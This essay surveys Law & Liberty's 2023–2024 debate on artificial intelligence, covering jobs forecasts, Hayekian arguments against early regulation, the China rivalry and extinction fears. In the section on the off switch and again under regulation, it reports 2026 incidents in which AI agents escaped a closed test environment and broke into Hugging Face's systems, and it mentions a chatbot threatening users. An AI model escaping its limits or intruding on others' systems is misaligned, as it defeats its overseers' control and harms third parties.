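# Law &amp; Liberty's essays on artificial intelligence

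## The journal and its writers on AI

Law & Liberty is an online magazine of essays, reviews and interviews about the classical liberal tradition in law and politics. Its publisher is Liberty Fund, a private American foundation for the study of what it calls "a society of free and responsible individuals". After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the magazine's contributors began to argue about what AI would do to work and education, and whether governments should write special rules for it. Some of their disagreements stem from older ones among people who all speak of defending liberty.

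### The foundation and its magazine

Pierre F. Goodrich, an Indianapolis businessman and lawyer, founded Liberty Fund in 1960, according to *Liberty Fund Links*, a web page that reproduces older descriptions of the foundation's sites. Liberty Fund publishes books, with a list of more than 400 titles, and holds conferences for informal but serious discussion. It also runs several websites, including Law & Liberty, Econlib and AdamSmithWorks. The foundation states that it takes no part in political advocacy or policy making.

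Several of the AI essays recommend policy. One author wants an international protocol on AI backed by sanctions, while another wants the government to hold back. Law & Liberty carries a notice that opinions in the magazine are solely those of the writers and do not reflect the foundation's.

The site was first called Library of Law and Liberty, and its early description focused on the content and development of law under limited government. The current description includes politics, history and "other aspects of culture", which is broad enough to cover an essay on chatbots and the humanities. When the project was new, a writer in The American Conservative remarked on the range of Liberty Fund's book list. The foundation had published the free-market economists James Buchanan, Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, but also Richard Weaver and Michael Oakeshott, whom traditionalist conservatives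 admire. The writer hoped that traditionalists would argue on the site with libertarians and with Straussians, the followers of the political philosopher Leo Strauss, and something like that has happened, at least on AI.

Richard Reinsch was the editor of Law & Liberty in May 2021, when RealClearPolicy's *Liberty Fund's Mission More Vital Than Ever* (2021) summarized his views on the teaching of American history. A later masthead, undated but evidently from before 2025, lists John G. Grove as editor. Grove previously taught political science at Lincoln Memorial University. The same masthead lists Reinsch as a senior writer; he had by then become editor in chief at the American Institute for Economic Research.

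Besides single essays, the magazine publishes debates in a section that Liberty Fund calls the Forum. A debate, such as the one on AI in March 2024, begins with a lead essay by one author. Other contributors respond over the following weeks, and the lead author then answers them. The lead author has the advantage of both picking the topics and having the last word, while a respondent has only one chance to object to how the lead essay frames the question.

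### Three outlooks and a license for AI models

Classical liberalism holds that individual liberty, markets and limited government under law should order society. Libertarianism is a stricter form that allows the state to do little beyond protecting people and property. Conservatism, in the sense relevant to these essays, holds that inherited institutions, moral limits and a given human nature deserve protection from disruptive change. Many people hold some mixture of these. The three views lead to the same conclusion on many questions, such as high taxes, but often to different conclusions on AI.

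Suppose a state legislature passes a law that bars companies from offering an AI model to the state's residents until a state agency has tested and licensed the model.

A libertarian can reject the law without knowing much about AI, because the objection is to needing permission at all, however carefully the agency runs its tests. On this view, the state has no reason to keep a developer from serving her customers if she has injured or defrauded nobody. If the model later does harm, the victim can sue, and a prosecutor can bring charges if there was a crime.

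A classical liberal accepts that the state may lay down general rules for commerce, so she has to judge this particular rule. She will ask whether existing law on fraud, negligence and crime already covers the harms that worry the legislature, whether the agency knows enough to tell in advance which models are dangerous, and who gains from the license. Many classical liberals would agree with The Advocates' *Freedom First*, an April 2026 essay against AI overregulation, that the largest companies gain, because they have the lawyers and contacts to shape the final rules, and small competitors then cannot afford to comply. *Freedom First* grants that AI does real harm, and denies only that the harm justifies whatever remedy a legislature chooses. A classical liberal who reasons this way will probably oppose the licensing law, but she could support a narrower one if someone showed her a specific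 danger that courts could not deal with after the event.

A conservative is likely to begin with how the model affects the people who use it. If it is a companion chatbot that teenagers talk to for hours a day, he may see the license as much like an age limit on alcohol, an ordinary way for a community to protect its children. If it schedules deliveries, he may see the license as only another bureaucracy. His answer depends on the model's use far more than the libertarian's does, so conservatives can end up on either side.

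The three divide again if Congress overrides the state law, which lawyers call preemption. Some Republicans in Congress proposed doing this in the spring and summer of 2025, through a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that would have voided existing laws and blocked new ones. American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025) treats the fight over this moratorium as the moment when the rifts in the Trump administration's coalition became clear. It describes a split between social conservatives, who value stability and look to human nature for guidance, and "technolibertarians", who want innovation without prior permission. The article proposes conservative AI regulation, so its unflattering picture of the technolibertarians comes from an opponent. Its account of where the coalition split is still useful, because the two groups were allies on most other things.

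Not all believers in limited government welcome preemption, either. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* concedes that California, Colorado, Texas and a dozen or so other states have enacted or proposed conflicting rules that make compliance difficult. But it objects more strongly to a reported federal order that would replace them with a national framework enforced by federal agencies.

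### The essays of 2023 and 2024

The arguments discussed below come from five essays in the magazine, two by Rachel Lomasky and one each by Lee Trepanier, Dominique Lazanski, and Brandon Weichert. These essays are a sample of what Law & Liberty has published on AI, which includes at least one more response in the 2024 debate. All five date from the first year and a half or so after ChatGPT's release, so they do not cover what the magazine's contributors thought of the moratorium or of the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

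Trepanier's *How AI Could Save Liberal Education* came first, in March 2023, when college administrators were still calling emergency meetings about ChatGPT. It took the unusual position that the chatbot might help universities by pushing them back toward liberal education, meaning study for its own sake. Trepanier is chair and professor of political science at Samford University in Alabama, and he also edits a book series on politics, literature and film. He therefore knows first-hand the system of measured "learning outcomes" that he blames for flattening college teaching. He also predicts that AI will threaten teachers of engineering, nursing and accounting more than teachers of Homer and Nietzsche. Because this prediction favors his own field, readers have reason to want evidence from outside the humanities, though not to dismiss it.

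In the same essay Trepanier disagrees with John O. McGinnis, a professor of constitutional law at Northwestern University who wrote *Accelerating Democracy* (2012). McGinnis had written that ChatGPT is connected only to the words people have written about the world, not to the world itself. Trepanier expected better technology to overcome that limit. Trepanier is an associate editor of Law & Liberty and McGinnis is a contributing editor, so even the magazine's own editors had no common view of what the new programs could do.

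The larger debate began a year later with Lomasky's *A Long View on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which the magazine published on March 1. The higher-education site Minding the Campus reprinted it. Lomasky, a data scientist, had written about AI for a similar audience in 2018, when she contributed a response to a discussion of robots and citizenship at Cato Unbound, an online journal that also builds its issues from a lead essay and replies. As Cato Unbound's *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives* (2018) summarizes her view, bots did well at specialized tasks but could not adapt their knowledge to new circumstances, which even children did far better.

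By 2024 she accepted that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and that it does well on the law school admission test. She still thought the excitement about AI was excessive, and the fears even more so. Her training shows in the technical parts of the essay, where she explains why building a leading model already cost more than $100 million and how human trainers correct a model's answers. It helps her less on the future of employment, which is as much a question for economists and historians as for engineers.

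Asheesh Agarwal and Vinay Agrawal wrote one of the responses. In her closing reply, Lomasky thanks them for explaining the importance of keeping pace with China and reports their warning that Western reluctance to adopt generative AI could lead to Chinese supremacy. Lazanski, in her own response, says they agree with her and Lomasky that AI will bring innovation and abundance. Their essay, or at least a draft, must therefore have been circulating by mid-March.

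Lazanski's response was *AI in a Free Society*, which RealClearBooks, a site that collects links to essays and reviews, listed on March 14, 2024. Lomasky's reply makes the authorship clear, since it credits Lazanski with reflections on AI and freedom and with the thought that war might become unmanned or end altogether, both of which appear in this essay. Lazanski calls Lomasky a friend and says she would like a "classical liberal AI chat". She argues for light-touch regulation that relies on enforcing existing law after the fact, with few rules specific to AI. She takes her definition of AI from the software entrepreneur Marc Andreessen. She discloses that he invests in the technology but does not treat this as a reason for caution about what he says.

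A week later, on March 21, RealClearBooks listed Weichert's essay, *Anti-Human Intelligence*. It fits Lomasky's description of Weichert's response as opening with a quotation on the importance of being a generalist. The essay opens with the novelist Robert Heinlein's list of things a human being should be able to do, from changing a diaper to planning an invasion. Weichert's main charge is that AI will replace people and diminish those it does not replace. He describes himself as a conservative and refers to colleagues at the Pentagon, and he accordingly also devotes a good part of the essay to military rivalry with China and Russia.

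The labels don't fit Weichert neatly. He wants an international protocol for AI, with sanctions on technology sharing for those who break it, and a libertarian would find little to like in that. Yet he also opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because he thinks it would speed America down "the road to serfdom", a phrase that is the title of Hayek's best-known book. Lazanski also draws on Hayek, for the idea of the "fatal conceit", the belief that planners can design a social order although the knowledge it needs is spread among many people. She uses this idea to argue against regulating AI early, while Weichert uses Hayek's phrase to describe what AI itself might bring about.

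Lomasky answered them all in *The Promise of AI*. She gave most of the space to Weichert, since he had raised the most doubts, and took up the other two responses where they helped her case. Of the five people in the exchange, four expected AI to do a great deal of good and one expected it to do great harm. The pessimistic case therefore rested on a single essay, and Lomasky, its chief critic, had the last word. The four-to-one split doesn't measure opinion among the magazine's contributors, let alone among classical liberals or conservatives at large.

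## The 2024 dispute over AI's benefits and dangers

Lomasky and Weichert both expected AI to change a great deal of work and armies to use it. They disagreed about whether earlier inventions are a good guide to AI's effects. Lomasky thought that AI would mostly take over parts of people's jobs, as earlier machines had, and leave society richer. Weichert thought that AI would break this pattern because it could learn to do whole jobs by itself. Some of their claims were specific enough to check against events up to late 2026.

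### Lomasky's argument from history

In Law & Liberty's lead essay, Lomasky relies on Amara's Law, which holds that people tend to overestimate a new technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. She supports the first half with forecasts that proved too optimistic. She writes that in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing thought human-level machine intelligence was about fifty years away, and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky later expected it around the 1990s. Long periods of little progress, the "AI winters", followed such predictions. She attributes some of the excitement to the "Eliza Effect", in which a program that handles language well makes people too optimistic about AI in general.

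These examples are weaker than they look. Lomasky herself says that generative AI now passes the Turing test, so on that measure Turing was only about 25 years too early. Amara's Law gives no way to tell when the short run ends, and its second half supports Weichert's view as well as hers, because he expected much of the damage to come over time.

Lomasky also argues that older machine learning was doing most of the useful work. Almost all the AI that companies ran in 2024 used traditional methods such as linear regression and decision trees. It priced airline tickets, caught fraudulent transactions and improved weather forecasts, and few people noticed. This is a fair correction to a debate that was almost entirely about chatbots. But a program that prices tickets can do nothing else, so its long and mostly harmless record is little guide to the effects of a model that can both draft a contract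 and write software. She notes that even the older methods led factories to replace unskilled floor workers with engineers and computer scientists, and she calls the social implications "complicated".

She expects AI to take over repetitive tasks that need no creativity, but rarely to eliminate whole jobs. Spreadsheets replaced bookkeeping clerks but increased the demand for accountants, and she thinks AI will likewise replace much of a paralegal's job and less of a lawyer's. In her closing reply, she also cites London taxi drivers, who once had to memorize 25,000 streets. Satellite navigation made the memorizing unnecessary, but people still want drivers.

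The taxi example shows that a job can survive the loss of one of its tasks, but it doesn't address pay. Once anyone with a phone can find the way, years of study no longer protect drivers from competition, so they can keep their jobs but lose much of the advantage that made them well paid.

Lomasky also writes that for most of American history roughly 5% of jobs became obsolete every year. She gives no source, and the figure cannot refer to whole occupations. If 5% of occupations had vanished each year since 1940, fewer than 2% of that year's occupations would have survived 80 years. Yet research by the economist David Autor, which Goldman Sachs cites, found that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, which leaves 40% in occupations that did. Her figure makes more sense as the share of individual positions that employers close each year. Employers close positions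 for many reasons, including bankruptcy and falling sales, so it would not measure technology's effect on jobs.

Lomasky's conclusion also depends on new jobs appearing fast enough. She expects language models to speed up job creation as well as job destruction, but her support for this is little more than the historical pattern. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reduces the debate over AI and jobs to how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strong the forces creating new jobs are. Lomasky was cautious about how soon AI would become reliable and confident about job creation. If AI improves faster than she expected, job creation would have to be even stronger for her forecast to hold.

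### Weichert's argument from replacement

Weichert accepts that the car made life better and, with some doubt, says the same of the internet. He thinks AI is different because it learns. By his account, developers feed a model enormous amounts of data until it becomes expert in a subject, and the model then perfects itself with little human involvement. In *Anti-Human Intelligence*, he asks what happens when such a system "simply takes peoples' jobs and keeps them". He doesn't argue that a machine able to learn any job could also learn the new jobs Lomasky is counting on, so he explains why people would lose their present jobs but not why they would stay unemployed.

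The claim about self-learning was premature in early 2024. The best models still relied on human trainers, which Lomasky thought far superior to earlier methods in which AI gave itself feedback. A year later her account had moved closer to Weichert's. Lomasky (2025), in *AI Disrupts Itself, Expect More of This*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding it for reaching good end states without telling it exactly how to reach them. She calls the method more "autodidactic" but does not say whether it changes her view of employment.

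In Weichert's account, white-collar workers lose their jobs first, many while still paying off the college debts they took on to qualify. The few who keep their jobs earn more, so inequality grows and feeds the revolutionary politics that he opposes as a conservative. The permanently unemployed come to depend on the state, which he compares to what "Europeans are used to". He asks how people without an income could do anything more fulfilling with their time, but he rejects a universal basic income and suggests nothing else for them to live on.

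All of this follows only if unemployment is very high and permanent. Weichert supports that premise with forecasts from consultants and banks, and he misreports the most important ones.

### The forecasts behind Weichert's numbers

Weichert writes that generative AI should displace at least 2.4 million US jobs "by 2024" while "harming eleven million more". The numbers match a forecast by the research firm Forrester, which expected generative AI to eliminate 2.4 million US jobs, or 1.5% of the total, by 2030 and to influence another 11.08 million. BigDATAwire (2023) reported the forecast in September 2023, six months before Weichert's essay came out. According to IT World Canada's *AI will influence more jobs than it replaces*, Forrester put the losses for 2023 at 90,000.

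Weichert's date is therefore six years too early, and "harming" is also the wrong word. As TechSpot reported, Forrester defined an influenced job as one where employers reshape the work and retrain staff to use the new tools. Forrester did not predict that all 11 million workers would be worse off, though some may well be.

His largest number is the 300 million jobs worldwide that he says Goldman Sachs expects to be "lost or degraded". The bank's economists wrote in March 2023 that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. If AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as one full-time job, even if all four people stay employed. The economists thought about two-thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree, and that AI could take over a quarter to a half of the work in those. They expected AI to complement most jobs more than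 replace them. The phrase "lost or degraded" appears in a secondary account published by HCI, not in Goldman's own summary of the research.

However, RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs* (2023) reported that the same economists thought AI could replace 7% of US jobs, more than four times Forrester's 1.5%. Weichert could have cited that figure as it stood.

Weichert has better support when he cites the consulting firm McKinsey for the view that AI will affect white-collar work most. McKinsey's *Shaken, not scurred* (2023) says that earlier automation mainly affected workers without college degrees, and that generative AI will probably have its greatest impact on the work of people who have them. But Weichert treats this forecast of changes to people's work as a forecast of who will be out of work, and McKinsey did not expect workers with degrees to lose their jobs in huge numbers.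 Michael Chui, a partner at the firm's research institute, told reporters that the change "probably won't be that kind of catastrophic thing", according to BusinessLIVE (2023). McKinsey thought low-wage workers were the most likely to need a new occupation, as Axios' *Low-wage earners are 14 times more likely to lose jobs to AI* (2023) reported.

### Employment up to 2026

By early 2026 the mass unemployment that Weichert feared had not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in January, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (March 2026). The bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that the technology sector's share of total employment had fallen below its long-term trend. Management consultants, call center workers and graphic designers had also lost some work to AI. These groups are small, and Briggs saw no significant AI-led change in the mix of jobs across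 the economy.

Briggs's main forecast is that AI will displace 6–7% of workers over about ten years. If the change is spread over the decade, he expects it to add 0.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate. For unemployment to rise so little, most displaced workers would have to find other work fairly soon, as Lomasky predicts. Briggs warns that the effects would be much larger if the losses came early.

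Some of the new work already exists, as construction jobs linked to building data centers have grown by 216,000 since 2022. But Briggs's colleague Evan Tylenda points out that people who lose office jobs may not be suited to the jobs most in demand, which include both skilled trades, such as electrical work, and low-paid jobs in cleaning and home care. An analyst who ends up cleaning offices is not counted as unemployed, but she has suffered the downward mobility that Weichert described.

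Rising unemployment among young graduates may be an early warning of AI's effect on jobs. Kyla's *Is AI Going to Destroy Our Lives or Not?* gives an unemployment rate of 5.6% for college graduates aged 22 to 27, up from 3.6% before the pandemic. It is hard to know how much of this rise to blame on AI. Strohl, of Georgetown University, puts the rate for recent graduates at 4.8% in June 2025, against 7.4% for all workers aged 22 to 27. If AI were the main cause, graduates would probably be doing worse than people without degrees, since graduates' work is more exposed to AI. Goldman Sachs attributes the general slowdown in hiring in late 2025 to uncertainty over tariffs and a sharp fall in immigration.

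Ma (2025) reported that workers from "non-routine cognitive" occupations, which are mostly professional and managerial, had for the first time become a larger share of the unemployed than workers from non-routine manual jobs. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a group's share of the unemployed depends partly on its size. As more people take up professional work, more of the unemployed will be professionals, even if their risk of losing a job stays the same.

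Announcements of layoffs are a poor guide too. Forrester's *AI And Automation Will Take 6% Of US Jobs By 2030* says that nine out of ten clients planning to replace staff with AI have no finished application that could do the work. The firm concludes that most such layoffs are financially motivated. This evidence comes from conversations with its own clients, so it is suggestive at best. Forrester has nevertheless raised its forecast, and now expects AI and other automation to eliminate 10.4 million US jobs by 2030. It attributes half of those losses, about 5.2 million, to generative AI, which is more than twice the number that Weichert misdated.

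The employment figures so far favor Lomasky. But they do not compare similar workers with and without exposure to AI, so they could easily hide a moderate effect on particular groups. Most of them also predate the models released later in 2026.

### Coding tools

Lomasky was less accurate about how fast AI would improve. In 2024 she wrote that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had the abilities of an entry-level engineer. Language models could debug code and write simple functions, but she thought they were "far from" being able to improve their own code, which she equated with the "Singularity", the point at which AI improves itself without human help.

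The first part was out of date within two years. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes the model that Anthropic released in September 2025 as excellent at coding and long agentic tasks. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he was praising his own company's product. But Forrester also says it raised its forecast of job losses partly because AI agents have arrived since 2023, though it calls them only "agent-ish" for now.

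Building a better model takes more than writing good code, so neither account settles whether an AI can improve itself without help. Still, a model that carries out long programming tasks can contribute more to its successors than one that writes simple functions. Lomasky expected progress to accelerate, though probably not this quickly.

Lomasky bases her argument about jobs on tools that help people with simple tasks. If AI also does the difficult parts of a job, including deciding what to do next, people will have fewer tasks left. So far employers have adopted these abilities more slowly than developers have produced them, and Briggs expects wide adoption to take around ten years. Because of this delay, Lomasky may be right about employment for now even if she is wrong about capability.

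She does not seem to have become more worried. The Civitas Institute, a research center at the University of Texas at Austin, lists an August 2025 essay of hers called *The AI Reaper Isn't Coming*. In her essay on DeepSeek, she revised a different concern from 2024, that only a few rich companies could afford to build leading models. She thought a powerful and relatively cheap open model allayed it, though she estimated that DeepSeek's full costs exceeded $100 million. Liberty Fund's economics site, Econlib, later published an essay that repeats her argument from creative destruction, the process by which new industries displace old ones. It says that reports of AI layoffs cover the jobs lost but leave out the new ones that nobody can yet see.

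### Extinction and the off switch

Lomasky calls much of the fear about human-level AI "hysteria". She objects that people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity give no credible explanation of how it would happen, and do not explain why we could not just shut the system down "at the first sign of trouble". She adds that such fears distract from present harms like prejudiced decisions and loss of privacy.

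Weichert does little to answer her. He cites warnings from Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and suggests that AI might destroy humanity to remove a threat to itself, "just as in many science fiction films". He also quotes threats that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot made to users, such as a claim that it could destroy anything it wanted, but these don't show that it could carry them out.

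Libertarians still commonly demand a mechanism. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes this demand of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The review calls their case a "daisy chain of thought experiments". People who fear extinction often reply that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat him. This is a reasonable answer to someone who wants every step spelled out, but it does not show that a superhuman AI would act against us, which is the claim that most needs an argument.

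Lomasky's point about shutting a system down assumes more than she admits. Someone has to notice the trouble early, and whoever controls the system has to be willing to give up what it earns or does for them. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* observes that nobody is in a legal position to obey Yudkowsky's call to "shut it down". That is true of AI as a whole, but a company can switch off a model on its own computers.

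Events in the summer of 2026 tested the assumption that problems would be noticed early. LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious containment failures, in which AI agents got beyond the limits set for them. In one July failure, OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

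In cases like these, the first sign of trouble may be the damage itself, which gives reason to doubt Lomasky's confidence in early detection. It also makes it harder to rely on Marc Andreessen's assurance, which Lazanski quotes in her response, that AI is "controlled by people, like any other technology". But an agent that breaks into a company's systems has not necessarily resisted being switched off, and the incidents don't show how AI could cause extinction.

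### War and the rivalry with China

Weichert's last argument is that competition between powers discourages restraint. China and Russia are developing AI weapons, and he is almost certain that China will not stop on its own. Each power therefore hurries and gives its systems more data and more serious decisions, so a malfunction could be catastrophic even if the AI has no aims of its own.

Agarwal and Agrawal start from the same rivalry but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In Law & Liberty's *Winning the AI Race*, they argue that China has more data because it has few privacy constraints, that its government pays for research, and that it steals what it cannot develop. They add that 80% more AI patents were filed in China than in the United States in 2022, though a count of patents doesn't measure their quality. They fear that America will slow itself down with early rules, whereas Weichert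 hopes for an international agreement.

Lomasky sides with Agarwal and Agrawal, but her reassurance about war is inconsistent. She suggests that the most terrible weapons tend to cause the fewest deaths because people recoil from using them, and that drone soldiers may prove too horrific to deploy. Yet her lead essay had already said that autonomous weapons were deployed in Ukraine. Her historical examples are nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since the Second World War, and poison gas, which she says treaties banned because it was so horrific. If a treaty helped keep gas off the battlefield, that is a reason to take Weichert's proposal seriously.

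In July 2025 the Trump administration gave its AI action plan the same title as Agarwal and Agrawal's essay. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* notes this and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance. The Pentagon's request for AI money had already risen from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

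A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested Weichert's claim about restraint. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, but in September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Weichert had expected the pressure to drop safeguards to come from rivals abroad and ambitious technologists at home, but in this case it came from the U.S. government.

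## The case against early regulation

In her contribution to the 2024 debate, Lazanski worries about governments limiting what companies may build. She would rely on consumers, competitors and existing law to deal with most of what goes wrong. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, the company wanted limits on AI and the government refused them.

### The argument from dispersed knowledge

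Lazanski makes her central argument in a few sentences and leaves some steps unstated. In full, it runs roughly like this:

1. Many different people hold the knowledge of what AI is good for and where it fails, and much of that knowledge will exist only after they have tried things.
2. A regulator who acts before then has to guess which uses and harms will matter.
3. Rules based on such guesses steer AI toward an outcome that the regulator chose in advance.
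4. Early regulation therefore repeats the "fatal conceit" that Hayek saw in socialism.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Even Lomasky misjudged how fast AI would learn to write software, and a legislature would probably have done no better. The third is weaker. It holds for a law that tells developers what to build, but a ban on selling models that help people make nerve gas leaves every other use open. Lazanski does not distinguish between these two kinds of rule. She says people who want to regulate "or over-regulate" AI are putting the precautionary principle into practice. In its strict form, that principle keeps a technology off the market until someone shows it is safe, but a law that makes companies report accidents does not require such proof.

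In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), subtitled *The Errors of Socialism*, Hayek attacked the belief that a central authority could replace markets and inherited rules with a deliberate design, a much broader target than safety rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he accepted that a state can ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, and still preserve competition. He asked only whether each rule's benefits exceeded its costs. Notice & Comment's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation* opens by quoting *The Fatal Conceit* on how little people know about what they imagine they can design. It concludes that agencies should stop assuming they can get a rule right the first time, which is an argument for revising rules rather than doing without them.

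Lazanski also misstates a term from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Lazanski describes a conflict between "dynamists", who welcome open-ended change, and "statists", who want to plan progress from above. Postrel's word is "stasists", and only some of them are planners. Others want to keep or restore an older way of life, and they may distrust the state as much as Lazanski does. Lazanski's version leaves out this second group, but Weichert is closer to it, since he complains that specialization has stripped people of their humanity.

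Adam Thierer, whom Lazanski cites, restated the Hayekian case in September 2026 in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*. He applies it to alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. He argues that alignment is not an equation experts can solve, and that it can become a pretext for political control. He asks whose values the systems would follow and who would impose them. These are good questions if an agency wants to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. They have less force against a rule meant to stop AI agents from breaking into other companies' computers, because people with very different values can agree on such a rule.

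Thierer also reports that the heads of many major AI labs have asked the government to help slow some kinds of AI development. On Hayek's view, people close to the work know things that officials do not, so their request deserves some weight. But companies may also want rules that hurt their competitors. *Law Proofing the Future*, by Dickinson, cites the economist George Stigler's conclusion that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. That motive fits the executives better than the employees who, Thierer mentions, resigned over their fears.

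### Three freedoms and four guidelines

Lazanski distinguishes three freedoms that bad policy could damage. The freedom to innovate covers making, buying and selling technology, and excessive regulation threatens it. Freedom of speech includes debate and the creation of knowledge, and a rule that sorts speech into right and wrong threatens it. Freedom of choice lets people decide whether to use AI products, and they have less of it when blocked innovation leaves them few products to choose from.

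She traces all three threats mainly to regulation, but companies can limit choice too. American Affairs reports that Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to children's accounts through a Windows update, without telling the parents who managed them. Job applicants also don't choose to have an employer's AI screen their résumés.

Governments can also threaten speech without passing any AI rules. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms, so light-touch regulation would not have protected the company.

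To guard speech, Lazanski borrows four guidelines from *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool:

- The First Amendment applies fully to all media.
- Anyone may publish at will.
- Enforcement comes after the fact, and not by prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication.
- Regulation is a last resort, and whoever wants it has to prove the need.

Pool wrote these for "electronic" speech, and they suit a chatbot's answers well. They are less suited to an AI agent that transfers money or runs commands on a server, because it can do damage without persuading anyone. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, conclude that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation.

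Lazanski adds that existing criminal law will deal with AI-generated sexual images of children, and that a law will cover any other criminal offense. The second claim is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't cover harms that legislators have not yet made criminal or harms that nobody intended. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 700 OpenAI agents were involved in the Hugging Face break-in. To convict a person, a prosecutor would usually have to show that they intended the break-in or knowingly risked it.

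Dickinson makes a stronger case for existing law because he includes civil suits, contracts and property rights. He argues that such general rules do not go out of date when technology changes, whereas agencies often find their rules so much work to amend that they stop trying. The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook*, a conservative reply to this kind of argument, compares relying on general law to using laws against violence and negligence in place of seat belt laws and traffic lights. The objection is that general law sets no clear standard until someone has been hurt. The comparison is apt, but legislators had seen many car crashes before they required seat belts, so Lazanski could accept the seat belt law and still say that 2024 was too early for the AI equivalent.

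### Reputation in place of rules

In her lead essay for Law & Liberty, Lomasky expects companies to move toward responsible AI "independent of regulatory efforts". She argues that they want to avoid embarrassing headlines about bias, especially in healthcare, finance and criminal justice, and that they will converge on a few accepted standards, as they did in data privacy. Lazanski adds that companies with different codes of conduct will compete for customers, much as clothing and car makers do.

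The Civitas Institute lists Lomasky as chief data scientist at Flux, which helps organizations use AI responsibly. She admits that the best-performing models are often the hardest to explain, and that this will temper companies' efforts. Her privacy example supports her case less than it seems to, because the European Union's data protection law did much to bring about those standards.

The Daily Economy makes the same case in Hayek's terms. When an AI product misleads or harms people, its maker fixes it or loses customers, and these market responses draw on far more data than an oversight board could collect. This argument is plausible for faults that customers can see, but less so for a failure inside a laboratory, which outsiders may never hear about, or for harm to people who never bought the product.

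ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that developers have backslid on their safety commitments over the past year. ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it has reason to stress the failures. A law that made companies report safety failures would help Lomasky's mechanism work, because a company's reputation can suffer only from failures people know about. Competition also matters. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* prefers private governance to state laws that reach beyond a state's borders, but concedes that private governance tends to succeed only in competitive markets.

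### An AI constitution and an international protocol

Weichert thinks voluntary effort will not be enough, and he believes Lomasky partly agrees. He praises what he takes to be her suggestion that programmers around the world create an "AI Constitution", and writes that "such a regulatory framework is required", but she made no such suggestion. She describes Constitutional AI as a way to train a model with less human supervision. People write ethical guidelines, developers train the model on data that conforms to them, and a separate AI checks whether the model complies. A human audits the checker from time to time. A single company can do all of this itself, and the method gives outsiders no power to enforce the guidelines.

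For Weichert's international protocol to work, governments would have to agree on a text, inspectors would have to detect cheating, and the sanctions on technology sharing would have to hurt. He offers evidence only for the last condition, citing the damage American restrictions have done to Chinese technology companies. Lazanski's argument from knowledge is also stronger against a protocol than against a national law, because a mistake in a worldwide protocol would bind every country, leaving none free to adopt a better rule and show that it works.

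Still, the idea looks less remote than it did in 2024. LawAI's essay on China notes that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. It proposes a deal in which both countries slow down and the United States eases some of its technology restrictions, which would at least give China a reason to sign.

### A licensing board and a liability rule

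The argument from dispersed knowledge works much better against some laws than others. It works well against the state licensing law from the earlier example, which requires an agency to approve every model before release. To decide well, the agency must know how people will use a general-purpose program before the public has used it. It must also weigh the harms against benefits that will never appear if it refuses. The public will blame officials for approving a dangerous model, but nobody will notice a medical tool that a refusal prevented, so officials will probably refuse too often.

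An agency would need to know much less to issue a narrower license. If the only question were whether a model can escape from a sealed test environment, the agency's staff could try to find out without predicting the future of the economy. Pool's rule against prior restraint might still be an objection to such a license, but the fatal conceit would not. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would instead license the engineers and have them develop technical and ethical standards for their profession. People who understand the systems would then make the decisions, but a profession that controls its own licenses can use them to keep competitors out.

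A state could instead require no licenses but make developers pay for any harm that a victim proves their model caused. Courts would then judge events that have already happened, and developers, who know their models best, would decide which precautions are worth the cost. This rule fits Hayek's preference, which Dickinson cites, for abstract rules that apply to an unknown number of people and cases. Lazanski's argument from knowledge does not apply to it, even if a legislature passes it early, because she objects to rules that depend on forecasts and this one does not.

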